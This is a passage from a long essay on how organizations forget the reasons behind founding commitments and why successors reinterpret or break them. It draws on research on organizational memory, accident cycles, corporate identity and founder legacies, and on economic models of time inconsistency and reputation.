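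- External archives: former employees, regulators and newspapers have their own accounts.

The procedure, the supervisor's job and the rack of plates could all outlast every witness to the accident. But a newcomer would not learn about the leaking valve from these alone. The newcomer would need to hear the story from someone who knows it or read it in a document.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a company stores most of its working knowledge in routines. Each employee knows one part of the work and how to respond to signals such as an order or a gauge reading. As long as everyone keeps responding, the company can do things that no single employee could describe. In their view, a company remembers a routine mainly by carrying it out and loses it through disuse.

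A company can't rely on routine to preserve a refusal such as WhatsApp's rule against ads, because employees get very little practice in carrying it out, unlike workers who seal pipes every week.

### Remembering what to do but not why

Routines save effort partly by leaving out the reasons behind them. Levitt and March (1988) wrote that routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who did not live through it. A new worker can follow a routine to seal a pipe safely on the first day without studying forty years of accidents. The missing history starts to matter when conditions change or someone asks whether a step is necessary.

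Organizations often lose the reasons for a commitment during handovers. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026), a paper on Olympic projects, cites earlier research showing that memory can decay quickly when one team passes a project to another. The people who carry out a plan may receive it without the information behind its decisions.

When people forget the reason for a rule, what happens to the rule probably depends on how burdensome it is. A rule that is easy to follow can become an empty ritual. For example, workers sign a form saying the plate is in place without checking, or fit a plate too thin to hold back the pressure. Because the paperwork hasn't changed, managers may not notice that the rule no longer protects anyone.

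An expensive rule is an obvious candidate for removal. If each plate takes an hour to fit, a new manager looking for savings will ask what the plates are for, and "we have always done it" won't convince them. In *The Thing*, G. K. Chesterton (1929) imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to let him until he can say what the fence was for. This is good advice, but a company can follow it only if someone can still find out why the rule was made.

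Restraint usually costs money, so successors who don't know the reason for it are more likely to end it than to continue it as a ritual. People may still defend it if they have come to value it for its own sake, as Selznick described.

*Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that forgetting isn't always accidental or harmful. A company may be right to abandon a rule that no longer has a purpose. It may also forget on purpose, for instance by leaving out inconvenient promises when it tells its own history.

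### How fast does knowledge fade?

Economists usually model an organization's knowledge as a stock that leaks a little every month:

*K*ₜ = λ*K*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ

Here *K*ₜ is this month's knowledge, *K*ₜ₋₁ is last month's, λ (lambda) is the fraction the organization retains, and *q*ₜ is what it has newly learned. Studies of factories often use output to represent new learning, on the assumption that people learn by building things.

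Suppose a company starts with 100 units of knowledge and learns nothing new. If it retains 95% each month, it has 95 units after one month, 90.25 after two, and about 4.6 after five years (100 × 0.95⁶⁰). If it retains 99% each month, it still has about 55 units after five years, so a difference of four percentage points in monthly retention leaves it with nearly twelve times as much knowledge.

New learning can replace what a company forgets. To stay at 100 units, the first company has to learn 5 units every month and the second only 1. In this model, small monthly reminders preserve more in the long run than one memorable training course.

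In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated how quickly organizations lose knowledge, using records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standardized cargo vessels of the Second World War. They found that a yard's productivity depended much more on the ships it had built recently than on earlier ones. According to the physicist César Hidalgo's summary of their result, quoted in kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, knowledge decayed by about 15% to 25% a month.

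Later work found much slower forgetting. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to primary records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building. Thompson wrote that the resulting rates of forgetting "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts them at 3% to 6% a month. The table shows how much these figures matter if a yard stops building and learns nothing new.

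| Knowledge lost each month | Left after one year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | Almost none |
| 15% | 14% | Almost none |
| 6% | 48% | 2% |
| 3% | 69% | 16% |
| 1% | 89% | 55% |

Research on aircraft factories suggests why early estimates of organizational forgetting may have been too high. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed the costs of the MD-80 airliner for its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They looked at strikes, when production workers were away but supervisors and managers kept working. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal, both for the MD-80 and for Lockheed's L-1011. This is consistent with individual workers forgetting a little, but not with the company losing much of its knowledge.

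Kleiner and colleagues then built a model of the MD-80's costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of existing aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand spare parts, which the factory then has to take from unfinished planes. The model tracked costs closely without including organizational forgetting. An influential earlier study had found substantial forgetting at Lockheed, but this effect also shrank when Kleiner and colleagues allowed for shortages there, which they had to estimate indirectly.

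All these studies measured skill, and reasons may fade at a quite different rate. Workers use their skills every day, but may go years without anyone asking them why a rule exists. Lost skill also shows up quickly in production figures, because each ship or plane takes more labor, but those figures don't change when the last person who understood a rule retires.

The model's steady rate of loss may also be a poor description of how organizations forget reasons. If only one engineer knows why the plant uses metal plates, the plant loses that knowledge all at once when the engineer leaves, rather than 5% of it each month.

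### Learning from an accident, then forgetting it

A serious accident reminds everyone in an organization why a precaution exists. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that this effect wears off, so organizations focus on safety after an accident, then shift to other goals until the next one.

They developed this theory from the loss of two American space shuttles. In 1986 NASA launched *Challenger* despite some people's worries about its O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, and the shuttle was destroyed shortly after liftoff. An opinion article in the Star-Telegram recounts that NASA then increased the number and status of its safety staff and strengthened its procedures. Over time, meeting launch deadlines became more important again. In 2003 *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth.

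Haunschild and colleagues tested the theory on 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), companies applied for significantly fewer patents after an error, which the researchers took as a sign of less focus on innovation. The companies also tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, which the researchers read as concern for safety. The extra caution later declined. Haunschild and colleagues list staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without errors among the possible causes.

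The pattern is informative, but it may not show forgetting. A company can remember an accident and still decide to spend its money on something else. The extra testing may not show learning either, because the researchers counted a regulator's refusal to approve a new drug as a serious error, and a company whose drug has been refused has a commercial reason to run more trials.

NASA's history also raises doubt about whether better memory is enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concluded that the agency could not solve its problems simply through retirements, resignations or transfers. Constraints on the shuttle program had contributed to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and the board held the White House and Congress partly responsible. Better memory would not have removed those constraints, though it might have helped managers argue against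 them.

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer and former safety adviser at the British company ICI, blamed forgetting more directly. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he described industrial accidents that repeated earlier ones, sometimes within the same company. He argued that organizations have no memory of their own, because only people remember, and people move on. In his account, a plant adds a piece of equipment or a procedure after an accident. Ten years later, most of the staff have changed, and someone who wants to cut costs or raise output asks why it is needed. Nobody knows, so the plant drops the precaution and the accident happens again.

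Kletz recommended writing the reason for a rule beside the rule, retelling old accidents regularly and never removing equipment before finding out why it was there. His cases show convincingly that companies can forget in this way, but not how often they do, because when staff remember the lesson there is no second accident to write about.

A repeated disaster can also mean that a lesson never reached the part of the company that needed it. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and federal investigators urged the company to focus on safety. Five years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11. UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) describes this as forgetting and notes that court rulings on the second disaster pointed to cost cutting despite safety risks. But refining and drilling are different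 businesses, and the people on the rig may have known little about Texas City. At DuPont's La Porte plant, by contrast, part of the problem was that people at the plant itself had lost sight of known hazards.

### Why successful prevention weakens its own case

Suppose a plant without a certain precaution would have a major explosion about once every ten years, at random. Someone who worked there for ten years would have a 63% chance of being there for at least one. If the precaution reduces the rate to one every 200 years, the chance falls to about 5%. Most employees will then spend ten years carrying out the precaution without seeing what it prevents.

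They will still see what the precaution costs. They would expect a decade without an explosion if the precaution works, but they might also expect one if the danger was never very great. In the depreciation model, the precaution prevents the events that used to add to the plant's knowledge, while existing knowledge continues to be lost.

People may treat a period without another failure as evidence that they can relax. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* reports Polidoro's view that success in preventing a similar failure creates a false sense of security. Reporters and the public also lose interest, which reduces outside pressure to stay careful.

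The problem is worst in *process safety*, which means preventing rare, large releases, fires and explosions. Workers see falls and cuts often enough to remember why they need handrails and gloves. For reminders about explosions, they have to rely on near misses, drills or accidents at other companies. These are weaker than direct experience, and a manager under pressure can easily decide that an accident elsewhere could not happen at their own plant.

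### Can founders design a company's memory?

A founder usually knows why the company made its early commitments and can try to pass the reasons on. Bryant (2014) proposes in *Imprinting by Design* that founding teams can deliberately shape what their companies remember.

Bryant starts from *transactive memory*, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for the way people in a group rely on one another to remember things. One person might remember the details of a meeting's decisions, while everyone else remembers only whom to ask. The whole group remembers other facts, such as when and why the meeting took place. The details may be lost when that one person leaves, but the shared facts can survive any single departure. A founder should therefore want everyone to know the reason for a commitment.

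In Bryant's model, founders build shared memories by working together, telling one another about their pasts and choosing what to remember. These memories become part of the company through routines, artifacts and archives. Hewlett-Packard, for instance, has preserved the garage where its founders started. Founders might also record selected information about past failures in databases or operating procedures. Later employees learn from all of these, and their own experiences strengthen or weaken the founders' memories.

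The three forms differ in how well they preserve reasons. A garage can remind employees that the founders were inventive, but employees can't learn from it why the founders turned down a particular kind of business. They can learn that from an archive if they consult it. A routine can help if it includes the explanation, for example by requiring managers to read the record of the original decision before proposing a change.

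Bryant wanted to help young companies take risks and adapt, and some of the advice would work against restraint. For example, Bryant suggests celebrating stories of bold risk-taking, but employees who hear such stories may see an old prohibition as an obstacle the founders would have ignored. A founder who wanted restraint to last would have to preserve different memories, such as near misses and profitable offers the company refused.

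The proposal is also untested. Bryant collected no new data and noted that no study had examined whether founders' personal memories become part of an organization in this way. Most researchers studying transactive memory had instead looked at whether it helped teams coordinate and work efficiently. Bryant suggested following new companies over time through interviews, documents and observation, and made the practical advice conditional on what such research found.

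Zeiss offers some indirect support, because Abbe explained his reasons carefully. But his statutes also had legal force, so it is impossible to tell how much the explanations contributed. A better test would compare companies whose founders recorded their reasons with similar companies whose founders recorded only the rules, and see which rules successors kept once those rules became expensive to follow.

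## Does a company's identity protect a commitment or help to reinterpret it?

Employees who have forgotten the reason for a commitment may still keep it if they see it as part of what their company is. The management scholars Stuart Albert and David Whetten set out the idea of *organizational identity* in 1985, defining it as members' shared beliefs about what is central, distinctive and enduring about their organization (Anteby and Molnár, *Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity*, 2012).

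Paying suppliers is central to any restaurant chain and always has been, but it doesn't distinguish one chain from another. A logo can be old and distinctive without being central, because the company could redraw it and remain much the same. Chick-fil-A's Sunday closing is arguably central, enduring and distinctive. If the chain opened on Sundays, many of its employees and customers would probably feel it had become a different company.

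### Why identity might protect a commitment

Managers who treat Sunday closing as a business policy will ask what it costs, but those who think of Chick-fil-A as the chain that closes on Sundays may never ask. Andrew Cathy's remark that he has never calculated the lost sales fits this account. If nobody does the calculation, the commitment can become much more expensive without anyone proposing to end it.

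Employees may also take a breach personally, since many people describe themselves partly by where they work. Bednar and Brown write in *Organizational Ghosts* that earlier research suggests members resist change when they sense a threat to the features that define their group. Kirchner (2009) notes in *Organizational Identities and Institutions* that sociologists who study inertia likewise expect an organization's core to be harder to change than its periphery.

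The computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) had an identity of this kind. The management philosophy of its founders, Bill Hewlett and Dave Packard, was known as the HP Way and emphasized employees' well-being and their contribution to the company. Carly Fiorina, who in 1999 became the first outsider to run HP, later complained that people too often dismissed new ideas by saying they were not the HP Way. *Enrolling deceased founders in times of change or discontinuity* (Meziani, Sergi and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as her account of a company paralyzed by its past. The same resistance to new ideas could also have helped protect the founders' commitments.

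But the definition alone can't establish that identity protects a commitment. If a company drops a feature that everyone had called enduring, we can always say that the feature was never part of its identity. Whetten later argued that a feature need not be old to count as part of an organization's identity, because the organization can signal that it intends a recent commitment to endure. That makes the idea applicable to young companies, but signaling an intention doesn't show that the commitment will last.

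### The same words with a new meaning

The main challenge, *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* (Gioia, Schultz and Corley, 2000), argued that identity is fairly fluid because members' view of their organization depends partly on how outsiders see it. When the two views differ, members can try to change the outsiders' view or revise their own. They often revise their own without noticing because they keep using the same words.

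Suppose a founder says her company "takes care of its people", and everyone understands this to mean it doesn't lay them off. Twenty years later, sales fall and the company lays off a tenth of its staff with generous severance pay. Its managers say this is how a company that takes care of its people handles layoffs. They may well believe it, and new employees will learn the phrase with its new meaning. The company's identity seems unchanged, but it no longer has a commitment to avoid layoffs.

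Gioia and colleagues thought this instability was useful because it lets an organization adapt without its members feeling that they have lost it. But it also gives anyone relying on the original promise a good reason not to trust the wording.

Outside pressure can also force members to give up an identity they would have liked to keep. In *Identity Transitions via Subtle Adaptive Sensemaking*, Rerup, Gioia and Corley followed one organization for ten years, from its founding to its closure. Its members repeatedly found that they could not make it the organization they wanted, because groups inside and outside it expected different things. The organization changed its identity several times and still closed, so adapting does not guarantee survival.

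### How Snecma left its foreign partners out of its history

Anteby and Molnár thought researchers had paid too little attention to how an identity stays the same. They studied Snecma, a French aircraft engine maker whose identity was hard to reconcile with its conduct.

General de Gaulle's government created Snecma in 1945 around Gnome et Rhône, an engine company it had nationalized for working too closely with the German occupiers. The new company was meant to restore France's position in aviation. Its employees came to see French technological prowess and independence as central to Snecma's identity.

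But France did not have the expertise to build the engines its air force wanted, so the government hired 120 German and Austrian engineers and technicians, led by Hermann Oestrich, the former technical chief of BMW's jet engine program. They developed the ATAR, the military engine that established Snecma's reputation. From about 1970 Snecma relied on the American company General Electric (GE) in much the same way. Together they made the CFM56, which became the leading civilian engine in its class. GE contributed the core, the most complex part, and Snecma controlled only 27% of the engine's value. Yet Snecma's internal bulletins almost always described the two companies as equals.

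Anteby and Molnár analyzed 309 of these bulletins, published between 1953 and 1999. Fewer than five of the 5,622 pages mentioned the German engineers. Another 292 pages covered engines that Snecma made with GE, but only 18 discussed the collaboration itself. An article about the first orders for a new version of the CFM56 acknowledged GE in a brief footnote. Anteby and Molnár call this *structural omission*.

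When the bulletins did discuss the foreigners, they usually added something patriotic, a practice Anteby and Molnár call *preemptive neutralization*. Oestrich's 1973 obituary noted that he had become a French citizen. More than half of the 18 pages on the GE collaboration gave a patriotic reason for it, such as a request from the French government.

People can know a fact and still leave it out when they explain what their company is. Snecma's employees still had the information, unlike the employees in Kletz's accounts of industrial accidents. The German engineers' role was common knowledge at Snecma, and many of the 70 retired employees whom Anteby and Molnár interviewed had worked with GE. Yet in all but four interviews, the retirees said that Snecma manufactured the CFM56 and did not mention GE.

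Anteby and Molnár conclude that the omissions helped Snecma's identity endure. They show convincingly that the omissions and the identity persisted together for almost fifty years, but it is harder to establish that the omissions sustained the identity. Snecma belonged to the state and supplied the air force, so its employees might have thought of it as a national champion whatever the bulletins said. Editors of a company newsletter also have ordinary reasons to write about the company's own factories rather than a partner's factories in Ohio.

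Even so, if Snecma had promised to be technologically independent, its employees' sincere belief that it was independent would have been poor evidence that it was keeping the promise. If it had promised only to make France strong in aviation, working with GE may have been the best way to keep that promise. Both promises fit the identity that Snecma's employees described.

### How later leaders rework founding principles

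Leaders can also change which of the founder's principles they emphasize without rejecting any. In *Managing history* (2020), Sinha and colleagues describe how the Gallagher Group, a New Zealand family company known for electric fences, used stories about its past to modify its inherited strategic principles and change their order of priority. If a founder valued both caution and invention, for example, a successor can shift the emphasis to invention by telling more stories about the inventions.

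In *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (2020), De Cuyper and colleagues compare the imprints that build up over time after a company's founding to layers of sediment. A later layer may cover an earlier one without anyone having removed it, so employees can be loyal to "how we have always done things" even when someone other than the founder introduced those practices.

This seems to have happened at Malloy, an American book printer that Bednar and Brown studied. Jim Malloy founded it, but Herb Upton bought it in 1960 and ran it for almost forty years. One employee said that seeing the name Malloy painted on the factory wall made him think of Herb.

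Invoking the founder does not necessarily prevent this kind of change. Meziani and colleagues describe earlier research at the toymaker Lego suggesting that leaders could make larger changes by reaching back to the founder than by recalling recent events. They also cite a study of eighty years of the staff magazine at Desjardins, a Quebec financial cooperative whose founder, Alphonse Desjardins, died in 1920. Early articles quoted him to argue against change, but later ones portrayed him as a visionary who would have favored it.

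### Absent leaders as judges

Weber's methods of succession determine whom people should obey next, but not who may speak for their previous leader. Bednar and Brown studied this question while Malloy was merging with a rival printer, Edwards Brothers. They interviewed 20 current employees from each company about its history. The employees named 106 former colleagues in all, but everyone at Malloy mentioned Herb Upton and everyone at Edwards Brothers mentioned Marty Edwards, a former chief executive who had died in 2006. Neither man had founded his company.

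Bednar and Brown call such people *organizational ghosts*, meaning former members who have come to embody an organization's values and identity. Upton, one of them, was still alive at 87. Employees remembered what these men had done and imagined what they would do now, and Bednar and Brown found that this had three main effects.

Marty's memory could restrain people at Edwards Brothers. He had been slow and frugal, while his son John, who now ran the company, was more willing to take risks. When John proposed something bold, other executives told him that his father would be spinning in his grave. John said he felt his father's ghost "in the hallway" and took it as a warning not to ruin the company. But one colleague joked that while they were still saying Marty would never do it, John was already jumping and asking them to hold the net. The executives could invoke Marty as a respectable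 way to object, but this didn't give them the power to stop John.

It could also reassure people about a change. The newsletter announcing the merger included pictures of both men. It quoted Upton, who could speak for himself, as saying the merger was the right move. For Marty, it used a letter about teamwork that he had written in the 1980s. An executive nevertheless said of the two men, "We have their blessing". The merged company went out of business six years later.

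Finally, people used it as a standard to judge that others fell short. Upton had been famous for knowing every employee's name. A Malloy employee complained that John Edwards would never know his. He dismissed the excuse that John had more people to deal with, because "Herb would have dealt with it".

These were small family businesses with many long-serving employees, going through an upsetting merger, so ghosts were probably unusually prominent. Bednar and Brown expect a ghost to lose influence as those who knew the person leave. They warn that leaders might use a ghost to give an impression of continuity while replacing the values it stood for.

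### When both sides quote the founder

Meziani and colleagues examined three cases in which leaders invoked dead founders during a change, and how other people responded. They found that speakers could quote a founder, describe the founder's feelings, imagine the founder physically present, or show pictures. Quoting, which Fiorina mostly did, had the least emotional force.

In 2001 Fiorina proposed that HP merge with another computer maker, Compaq, and dismiss 10% of its workforce. She repeatedly cited a line from Dave Packard's book, "to remain static is to lose ground". Packard's son, David W. Packard, accused her in a newspaper advertisement of misappropriating his father's words. He offered another of his father's sayings, that more companies die of indigestion than starvation. He also told shareholders that his father and Hewlett had run HP so that they never had to dismiss people because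 business was bad. Dick Hackborn, a director who had worked with both founders, sided with Fiorina and recalled that they had encouraged him to ignore critics.

The merger passed with only 51.4% of the vote, whereas shareholders usually approve mergers overwhelmingly. Meziani and colleagues think Fiorina's opponents were more persuasive partly because they had known the founders and she had not. That is plausible, but HP's share price also fell 18% when she announced the deal, which gave shareholders a simpler reason to vote against it.

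In 1999, the president of Desjardins, Claude Béland, wanted to replace the cooperative's regional bodies with a single central federation. Nobody on either side had known the founder. The staff magazine printed a 1920 letter in which the dying founder proposed a central federation, along with a scene from a children's comic about his life. The letter was genuine, but the magazine had cut passages and added a signature to make it look like a scan of the original. A brochure imagined what the founder would do if he were still alive and concluded that he would support the restructuring.

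René Croteau, a retired adviser who knew the cooperative's history well, replied that Desjardins would have been furious. He pointed out that the same letter had allowed the local banks to approve, amend or reject the founder's plan, and accused Béland of manipulating the process. Few others took up his argument, and the local banks' representatives approved the restructuring by a large majority.

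The contrast between HP and Desjardins suggests that leaders can interpret a founder more freely once the people who remember him have died, especially if the leaders control the archive and the magazine. Three cases can't establish this, because they differ in so many other ways. But the contrast also suggests a limit to what Abbe could achieve at Zeiss by writing down his reasons. Later critics can use a document to check what the founder said, as Croteau did, but leaders can also quote it selectively.

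Reinterpretation can also be welcome. The French chef Bernard Loiseau died in 2003, and his widow, Dominique, kept his restaurant going. When it lost one of its three Michelin stars in 2016, she said customers still came for the "spirit of Loiseau", but gave his former deputy more freedom to cook in his own style. Only four of Loiseau's recipes stayed on the menu. Customers praised her for preserving his legacy, and Meziani and colleagues found no public opposition to how she spoke about him.

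### Does the commitment name an act or a quality?

In most of these disputes, people appealed to a quality that could support more than one decision. Some could also point to an act that an outsider could check, whether or not anyone had promised it.

| Organization | Quality | Observable act |
|---|---|---|
| Snecma | French technological prowess | Developing engines without foreign partners |
| Malloy | Care for employees | Knowing every employee's name |
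| HP | Readiness to change | Not dismissing people when business is bad |
| Desjardins | The founder's cooperative principles | Letting local banks reject a plan |
| Loiseau | The "spirit of Loiseau" | Cooking his recipes |

One way to test whether a commitment is open to reinterpretation is to ask someone outside management, before any dispute arises, what the company would have to do to break it. Anyone can see that opening on a Sunday would break "we close on Sundays", but nobody can say what would break "we act responsibly", because a manager who releases a risky product and a manager who holds it back can both claim to be acting responsibly. A company can also change the wording of a commitment, as OpenAI did with its mission, but outsiders can then compare the two versions.

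An observable act can also clear a leader of blame. Desjardins's local banks voted on the restructuring, so Croteau could complain about how Béland won the vote but could not claim that the banks had no say.

The test applies to every word of a commitment. WhatsApp promised no ads "interrupting" users' communication, and that word left room for ads in a separate tab.

A precise rule still needs a purpose, so that employees can tell a reasonable exception from a breach. A company's identity can supply that purpose and make employees care about the rule. It protects a commitment best when employees see the promised act itself, and not just the quality it is supposed to express, as part of what their company is.

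Even then, a company can break the commitment if enough people with votes want it to. HP's shareholders knew that the merger would eliminate thousands of jobs and narrowly approved it. Fiorina could present the merger as a new expression of the founders' love of change, but nobody could reconcile the dismissals with a commitment not to dismiss people.

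## Why would a leader break a promise that was sincerely made?

A leader may remember a promise, understand the reason for it and still believe in it, yet break it. Economists explain this by *time inconsistency*, in which a plan that was best for a person when they announced it may no longer be best for them when the time comes to carry it out.

### Why people abandon their own plans

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) imagined someone deciding how to spread a fixed amount of spending over several years. Strotz argued that people who are free to reconsider such a plan later generally will not follow it, even if everything turns out as expected, because the weight they give to an event depends on how far away it is.

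A founder might count future costs and benefits at half their value and present ones in full. She promises that in five years her company will hold back a new product for a year of safety tests. The delay will cost 60 in year five and prevent harm worth 100 in year six. Today both are in the future, so she weighs a cost of 30 against a benefit of 50 and sincerely favors the delay. In year five the cost is immediate, so she weighs 60 against 50 and launches the product, even though she has learned nothing new.

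Strotz showed that this conflict disappears if people discount the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of waiting reduces an event's weight by the same proportion. But experiments suggest that people, and animals too, often give the present special weight, as Carrillo and Dewatripont (2001) note in *Promises, Promises…*

People who don't recognize this tendency in themselves keep abandoning their plans, but those who do have two options, according to Strotz. They can *precommit*, by removing the tempting choice or arranging a penalty for making it, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Or they can settle for a less ambitious plan that they expect to follow. Abbe precommitted when he gave his shares in Zeiss to a foundation. The founder in the example could instead promise a shorter delay, if she thought she would still accept it in year five.

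### When the reward comes before the cost

Time inconsistency can arise without a bias toward the present. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it can affect even a government whose aims never change and which knows exactly what its policies will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that their result holds even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of interest like the one between a greedy despot and his people.

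One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody live. If people were sure the government would never build levees there, they would stay away. But once there are houses on the plain, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the levees. It would have done better with a law against building houses there.

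Patents are like a company's pledge. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage them to invent. Once an invention exists, the public would benefit most if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to withdraw the promise. If inventors expected the government to do so, many would not do the work.

A pledge can bring in trust, staff or capital immediately, leaving only the cost of keeping it. Suppose a pledge will bring a company staff and investment worth 150 this year if people believe it, but keeping it will mean turning down a profit of 100 next year. The founder values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, so making and keeping the pledge is worth 150 − 90 = 60. A year later, the company already has the staff and investment, so keeping the pledge only costs it 100.

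If applicants and investors expect the founder to break her pledge, they won't believe it, and she will never get the 60. Being free to change her mind therefore leaves her worse off. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause. Even a leader who has thought carefully about the whole future may break a promise, because by the time she decides, nothing she does can change what people have already done in reliance on it.

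### Changed circumstances and changed leaders

A company can also break a promise because its circumstances change or because someone with different aims takes over. Suppose a founder promises never to lay anyone off. If she lays people off because a war unexpectedly destroys half her market, her circumstances have changed. If she sells the company to someone who never cared about the promise, and the new owner lays people off, the decision-maker has changed. If she gives in to the temptation to lay people off during an ordinary downturn, the kind she had in mind when she made the promise, the cause is time inconsistency.

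These causes also have different remedies. A founder can prepare for changed circumstances by writing exceptions into the promise, and for a change of leader by choosing her successor carefully. Neither helps much if she is later tempted to break the promise herself. She can guard against that only by attaching a heavy penalty to a breach or making one impossible.

Outsiders often can't tell which cause led a leader to break a promise. In *Norms and the theory of the firm*, Hart gives the example of a company that promises no layoffs unless "things are really bad". Managers and workers may both know whether things are that bad, but a court probably could not establish it. A leader who wants to break such a promise can say that the exception applies, and may believe it.

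Competition is a particularly difficult case, because leaders can often predict, when they make a promise, that a rival will not make the same one. Anthropic, for example, pointed to its competitors when it changed its safety policy. Meta's decision to put ads into WhatsApp is also ambiguous. Facebook itself gave the assurance about ads, and Mark Zuckerberg ran the company both then and when the ads arrived, so a new owner with different aims doesn't seem to explain the change. Facebook may never have meant the assurance, which presumably made the purchase easier in 2014 and was of little use to Meta by 2025.

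### When is a promise worth keeping?

A leader has a reason to keep a promise if breaking it would do lasting damage to the company's reputation. Suppose breaking a pledge gains a company 100 now but costs it 15 a year in lost trust, starting next year, and the leader multiplies the value of money by 0.9 for each year of delay.

An owner who expects to keep the company indefinitely adds up all the future losses:

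15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 15 × 9 = 135

This is more than 100, so the owner keeps the pledge. A successor who expects to stay four more years counts only the first four losses, which come to about 46, and so breaks the pledge. The successor may be as honest and patient as the owner, but will be gone before most of the damage occurs.

| Years the decision-maker expects to stay | Losses counted | If breaking gains 100 | If breaking gains 200 |
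|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | Break | Break |
| 12 | 97 | Break | Break |
| 13 | 101 | Keep | Break |
| No end date | 135 | Keep | Break |

If stronger competition raises the gain from breaking the pledge to 200, even the owner breaks it. A more patient owner, who values each year's money at 0.95 times the previous year's, would keep it because she would count the losses from breaking it as 285.

The example assumes that people notice a breach and keep punishing the company for it. If customers and employees forgave it after four years, the permanent owner would also count only 46. Hart explains that they might forgive it because refusing to deal with the company hurts them too, so both sides have a reason to resume business. But if the company expects forgiveness, it has less reason to keep its promise.

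Hart also discusses the possibility that people dislike breaking promises. In the example, the successor would keep the pledge if the discomfort of breaking it were worth at least 54. People probably feel worse about breaking their own word than about ending a promise they inherited, which is another reason to think a successor is less likely to keep a promise than the person who made it.

Hired managers may sometimes protect a company's reputation better than owners do. An owner collects the whole gain from breaking a promise, while a manager on a salary may get little of it and could lose the job. Business Record's *University Research* reports on theoretical work and an experiment by the finance researcher Thomas Rietz and colleagues, which found that separating owners from managers can help a company resist short-term temptation. They also found that the chance to repair a reputation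 later makes cheating more likely, especially where the owner is also the manager.

### Promising more than one expects to deliver

In the example, a promise is either kept or broken, but leaders can also keep part of one. Carrillo and Dewatripont studied people who know they are time-inconsistent and use promises to control themselves. How much of a promise they keep depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the breach.

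If a small shortfall does a leader little harm, and each further step away from the promise does more harm than the last, it makes sense for her to promise more than she expects to deliver. A founder might announce that the company will spend 100 a year on safety, knowing that it will probably settle at 80, because it would spend only 60 without the promise.

Carrillo and Dewatripont find that if the first small breach does most of the damage, people make only promises they will keep. Rules about observable acts often work this way. If Chick-fil-A opened its restaurants for business on one ordinary Sunday, opening on the next would do much less further damage. A promise to act responsibly has no such first breach, so a leader may break it through a series of small ones.

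Another person can help enforce a promise, but may also agree to relax it. In one of Carrillo and Dewatripont's models, a monitor can check on the work only by meeting the person who made the promise, and the two may renegotiate at each meeting. Without meetings there is no check, but constant meetings make the check worthless because the two keep renegotiating. They do best to meet occasionally, at times fixed in advance.

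### Can a company's name bind a successor?

A successor with only four years left would have more reason to keep a pledge if the company's good name were worth money to them when they left. Kreps (1990) modeled this idea in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*. A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If the seller honors that trust, each gains 1. If the seller abuses it, the seller gains 2 and the buyer loses 1. If the buyer doesn't trust the seller, both get nothing. A seller who will trade only once does better by abusing trust, so a sensible buyer won't trust that seller.

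In Kreps's solution, each seller still trades only once, but under a name bought from the previous seller at a price *p*. Buyers trust the name as long as no seller using it has abused trust. A seller who honors trust earns 1 and resells the name for *p*, for a net gain of 1. A seller who abuses trust earns 2 but has paid *p* for a name that is now worthless, for a net gain of 2 − *p*. If *p* is more than 1, honoring trust leaves the seller better off, so even a seller who trades only once wants to pass the name on intact.

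In the earlier example, lost trust still costs the company 15 a year after the successor leaves, a loss worth about 89 at the start. A successor who owned the company and could sell it after four years at a price that reflected its reputation would therefore count the full loss of 135 and keep the pledge. A manager paid in shares would make the same comparison on a smaller scale, provided the manager had to hold the shares until the end and investors valued the reputation correctly. If the gain from breaking the pledge were 200, though, even the owner would profit from breaking it.

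Kreps was also interested in promises that cannot cover every situation in advance. Itoh (2016) explains in *A Retrospective* that employees may let an employer decide how to handle the unforeseen if they trust it to act fairly. That trust lasts only if both sides share an idea of what counts as fair. Kreps thought of corporate culture partly as the shared principle for judging fairness and partly as the way a company communicates it. A company's reputation can hardly enforce a founder's principle if people cannot agree whether a successor has followed it.

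One weakness of the model is that the name is valuable only because buyers believe sellers will protect it. If buyers expected abuse, they would never trust anyone, and the name would be worth nothing.

Hart asks why a company's reputation for trustworthiness doesn't leave with the chief executive who earned it. He discusses an answer by the economist Steven Tadelis. In Tadelis's model, customers know how a company has treated people but don't notice when its owner changes. Hart finds it implausible that reputation matters only when customers are unaware of a new owner. It is especially implausible for companies with famous founders, whose departures make the news.

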